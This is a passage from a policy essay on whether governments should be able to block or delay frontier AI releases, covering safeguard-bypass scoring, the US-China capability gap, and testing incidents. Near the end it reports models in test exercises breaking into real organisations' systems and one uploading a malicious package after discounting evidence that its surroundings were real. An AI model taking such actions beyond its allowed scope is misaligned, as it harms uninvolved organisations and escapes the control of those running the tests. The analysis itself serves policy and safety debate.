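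Almost all the published evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the finding look minor, and the government may have known something it didn't disclose. But the basis for the order was unclear to some members of Congress too. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reports that two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, including Obernolte, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 18 June to ask what legal authority, technical criteria and review process the order relied on.

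The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The new filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* adds that officials would approve customers case by case, on unclear criteria. OpenAI complied but wrote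 that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

After more testing by CAISI, OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the launch. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

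That denial is the most worrying part of the episode. If the government made no decision, OpenAI had nothing to challenge in court, and nobody can check whether officials would treat another company the same way. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". These two cases don't justify "regularly", but the complaint about criteria is fair.

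### Should anyone have the power to block?

The main argument for a power to block a release is that the other remedies come too late. A fine after an engineered pandemic would not help the victims, and the developer could never pay for the damage. The developer also gets most of the profit from an early release but bears only a small part of the risk. In the hypothetical case, the competitor's launch gives the developer another reason to believe its own reassuring account of the test.

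There are three main arguments against the power: false alarms, political misuse and the loss of step-by-step release.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that two of every 100 major releases are truly dangerous, and that a test catches both but also wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The agency would block about seven models, five of them by mistake. This seems acceptable for biological weapons, since each mistake delays a release by a few weeks and each correct block might prevent a catastrophe. It is not acceptable for a bypass that yields nothing a weaker model can't already do.

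So the law should distinguish between findings by how much they matter. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have begun drafting a scale for bypasses of a model's safeguards. It would score each bypass on four things:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
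- how easily someone could find it

Amazon's discovery would apparently score near zero on the first. The help in the hypothetical case might score high, which would be a much better reason to delay a release. The companies writing this scale have products to protect, so a regulator should have independent experts check the thresholds they set. A second team could also repeat the decisive test within a week or so. That should remove some false alarms, though teams using similar methods may make the same mistake.

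Political misuse is harder to measure. A week before the order against Anthropic, Trump signed a memorandum that, according to FGS Global, lets agency heads end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including companies the government considers ideologically biased. An administration that judges AI companies partly by their ideology could be tempted to misuse a veto, though this doesn't show that politics lay behind the order.

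Anthropic's fixed list of violations would help, because it would have stopped an agency from acting on the Amazon report alone. Amazon's researchers were not Fable's independent evaluator under the law. That would have been the right result in June, but the same limit would have delayed action on a far more serious bypass. A better rule might let officials impose a block based on any credible technical finding, with the block lapsing after a short fixed period, say 14 days, unless a court extended it.

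The Fable case gives some support to the third objection, that a veto would end step-by-step release. Government, private and internal testers attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, but officials had a report of a bypass within three days of its release. Some faults probably appear only when many more people use a model. However, a block can be partial and still allow step-by-step release. The government let a group of American organisations have Mythos back on 26 June, four days before it lifted the remaining controls, and GPT-5.6 went first to selected partners. OpenAI objected mainly that officials chose the steps and might keep doing so.

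In the hypothetical biological case, the model would have to stay with trusted partners until its developer fixed the problem.

### Would a 30-day review lose the race with China?

Zuckerberg's warning that even a month's delay could endanger American leadership has support in Washington. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes David Sacks saying in June that America was "only six to nine months ahead", so every month counted. Meta's essay adds that falling behind would almost certainly be a bigger and longer-lasting security problem than any specific issue in AI's development. That may be true, but a month's delay matters much less if America stays ahead despite it.

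Researchers disagree about the size of the lead. Most compare closed models with open-weight ones, which is a reasonable substitute because Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal web page by yaroslavvb, gives one of the lowest estimates, based on scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI uses its own index of general capability, and its *Open-weight models* gives a separate figure for cyberattacks. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks, and CAISI tested one leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

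| Estimate (2026) | Gap in months | Share of the gap that 30 days would use up |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, June | About 2–3.5 | 28–49% |
| Epoch AI, general capability, spring | 4 | 25% |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests, May | 4–6 | 16–25% |
| Epoch AI, cyberattacks, October | 6–7 | 14–16% |
| Sacks, June | 6–9 | 11–16% |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | 8 | 12% |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests, May | 8–10 | 10–12% |

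The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't train their models on them. On those figures, a 30-day review would use up about a tenth of the lead. On the lowest estimate, it would use up nearly half, which would be a serious loss.

But these figures measure the gap between released models. The American company would still have the stronger model during the review and could keep working on the next one. Government agencies could use the model under review too, if developers gave them early access, as Google and Meta both propose. And if rivals copy innovations within months, as Zuckerberg argues, a later release would also delay some of the copying, because it is hard to copy a model that nobody outside the company can use.

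More importantly, a fixed delay does not accumulate. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 90 days, on days 0, 90, 180 and 270. With a 30-day review, it releases them on days 30, 120, 210 and 300. Every model, including the tenth, is released 30 days late. A six-month lead in released models shrinks to five months and stays there. The actual delay may be shorter than 30 days, because a review can overlap with testing the company would have done anyway.

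The delay would accumulate in at least three situations:

- **The next model has to wait.** If the company can't start its next model until the last one is out, perhaps because it needs the staff or the revenue, each cycle grows from 90 days to 120. The fourth model is then 120 days late, which would use up the whole lead on Epoch AI's general estimate.
- **Reviewers fall behind.** If developers finish four models a month and evaluators can review only three, the queue grows by one model a month. After a year, a new model would wait about four months before its review began.
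- **The delay applies to internal use.** AI models now help to build their successors, so keeping a new model away from a company's researchers slows the next one, which then slows the one after that.

The last of these applies to the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei proposed in November. He wants development to slow down, so this is not a flaw in his plan. But the argument about China is much stronger against that wait than against a 30-day review before release, unless Chinese developers accept a similar limit.

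The American lead also limits what a block can achieve. If open-weight models are six or seven months behind in cyberattacks, an ability that the government keeps off the market today may be free to download by next summer. In October Epoch AI reported that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 could turn published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. So a block mostly gives people time. That time can still be very valuable if they use it to repair software or to tighten control of the materials needed for a biological weapon, but much less so if they simply wait.

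### What a review before release would miss

Several of the most alarming incidents of 2026 happened while companies or their contractors were testing models, so a decision about public release could not have prevented them.

Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked an outside organisation. A letter to Zuckerberg from Blunt Rochester (2026), a Democratic senator, summarises what was known. Irregular, which Meta had brought in as an evaluation partner, was running an exercise in which a model attacks a practice system. A configuration mistake left the model connected to the internet, where it used a security flaw to break into a real organisation that had nothing to do with the test.

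Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents between 30 July and 9 September. In its September assessment, it said that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had again connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment. Google also confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Gemini had hacked three companies.

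Requiring more testing could make such accidents more common, because each dangerous test is another chance for someone to leave a connection open. The law would therefore have to cover how people run the tests. Blunt Rochester's questions to Meta are a good start. She asked who may approve running a model with fewer safeguards, whether anyone watched the tests as they ran, and when Meta told the victim. A compliance auditor could answer most of these questions from company records, without waiting for better science.

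The companies' plans vary widely in how well they cover internal use. Anthropic's framework requires risk reports to include internal models that are substantially riskier than the public ones, and it gives evaluators access to the developer's most capable models. Its main weakness is the six months between reports, which Amodei's November plan would fix. OpenAI's evaluation before release would not cover internal use, but its periodic assessments would examine powerful internal models and how the company monitors them.

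Hassabis encourages developers to have strong internal security and to vet key staff, but the testing body he proposes would test models only shortly before release. Google's proposed annual audit would cover internal use only if the developer's own safety framework covered it. Under Zuckerberg's plan, Meta's board would review releases, and the government would receive copies of unfinished models but have no say in how Meta tests them. Zuckerberg published the plan five days after Meta disclosed its security incident, timing that Chan and Ortutay noted. His essay mentions the security incident at Hugging Face but not the one at Meta.

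Even the plans that cover internal use might not require a company to report a break-in like Meta's. OpenAI's reporting duty applies to incidents "involving deployed models", which may exclude a model in a test. Anthropic's covers stolen weights, death or injury from a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A model that quietly hacks one company by mistake may fall under none of these. Legislators could fix this by requiring developers to report any unauthorised entry by their models into an outside system, even if it does little damage or happens during a test.
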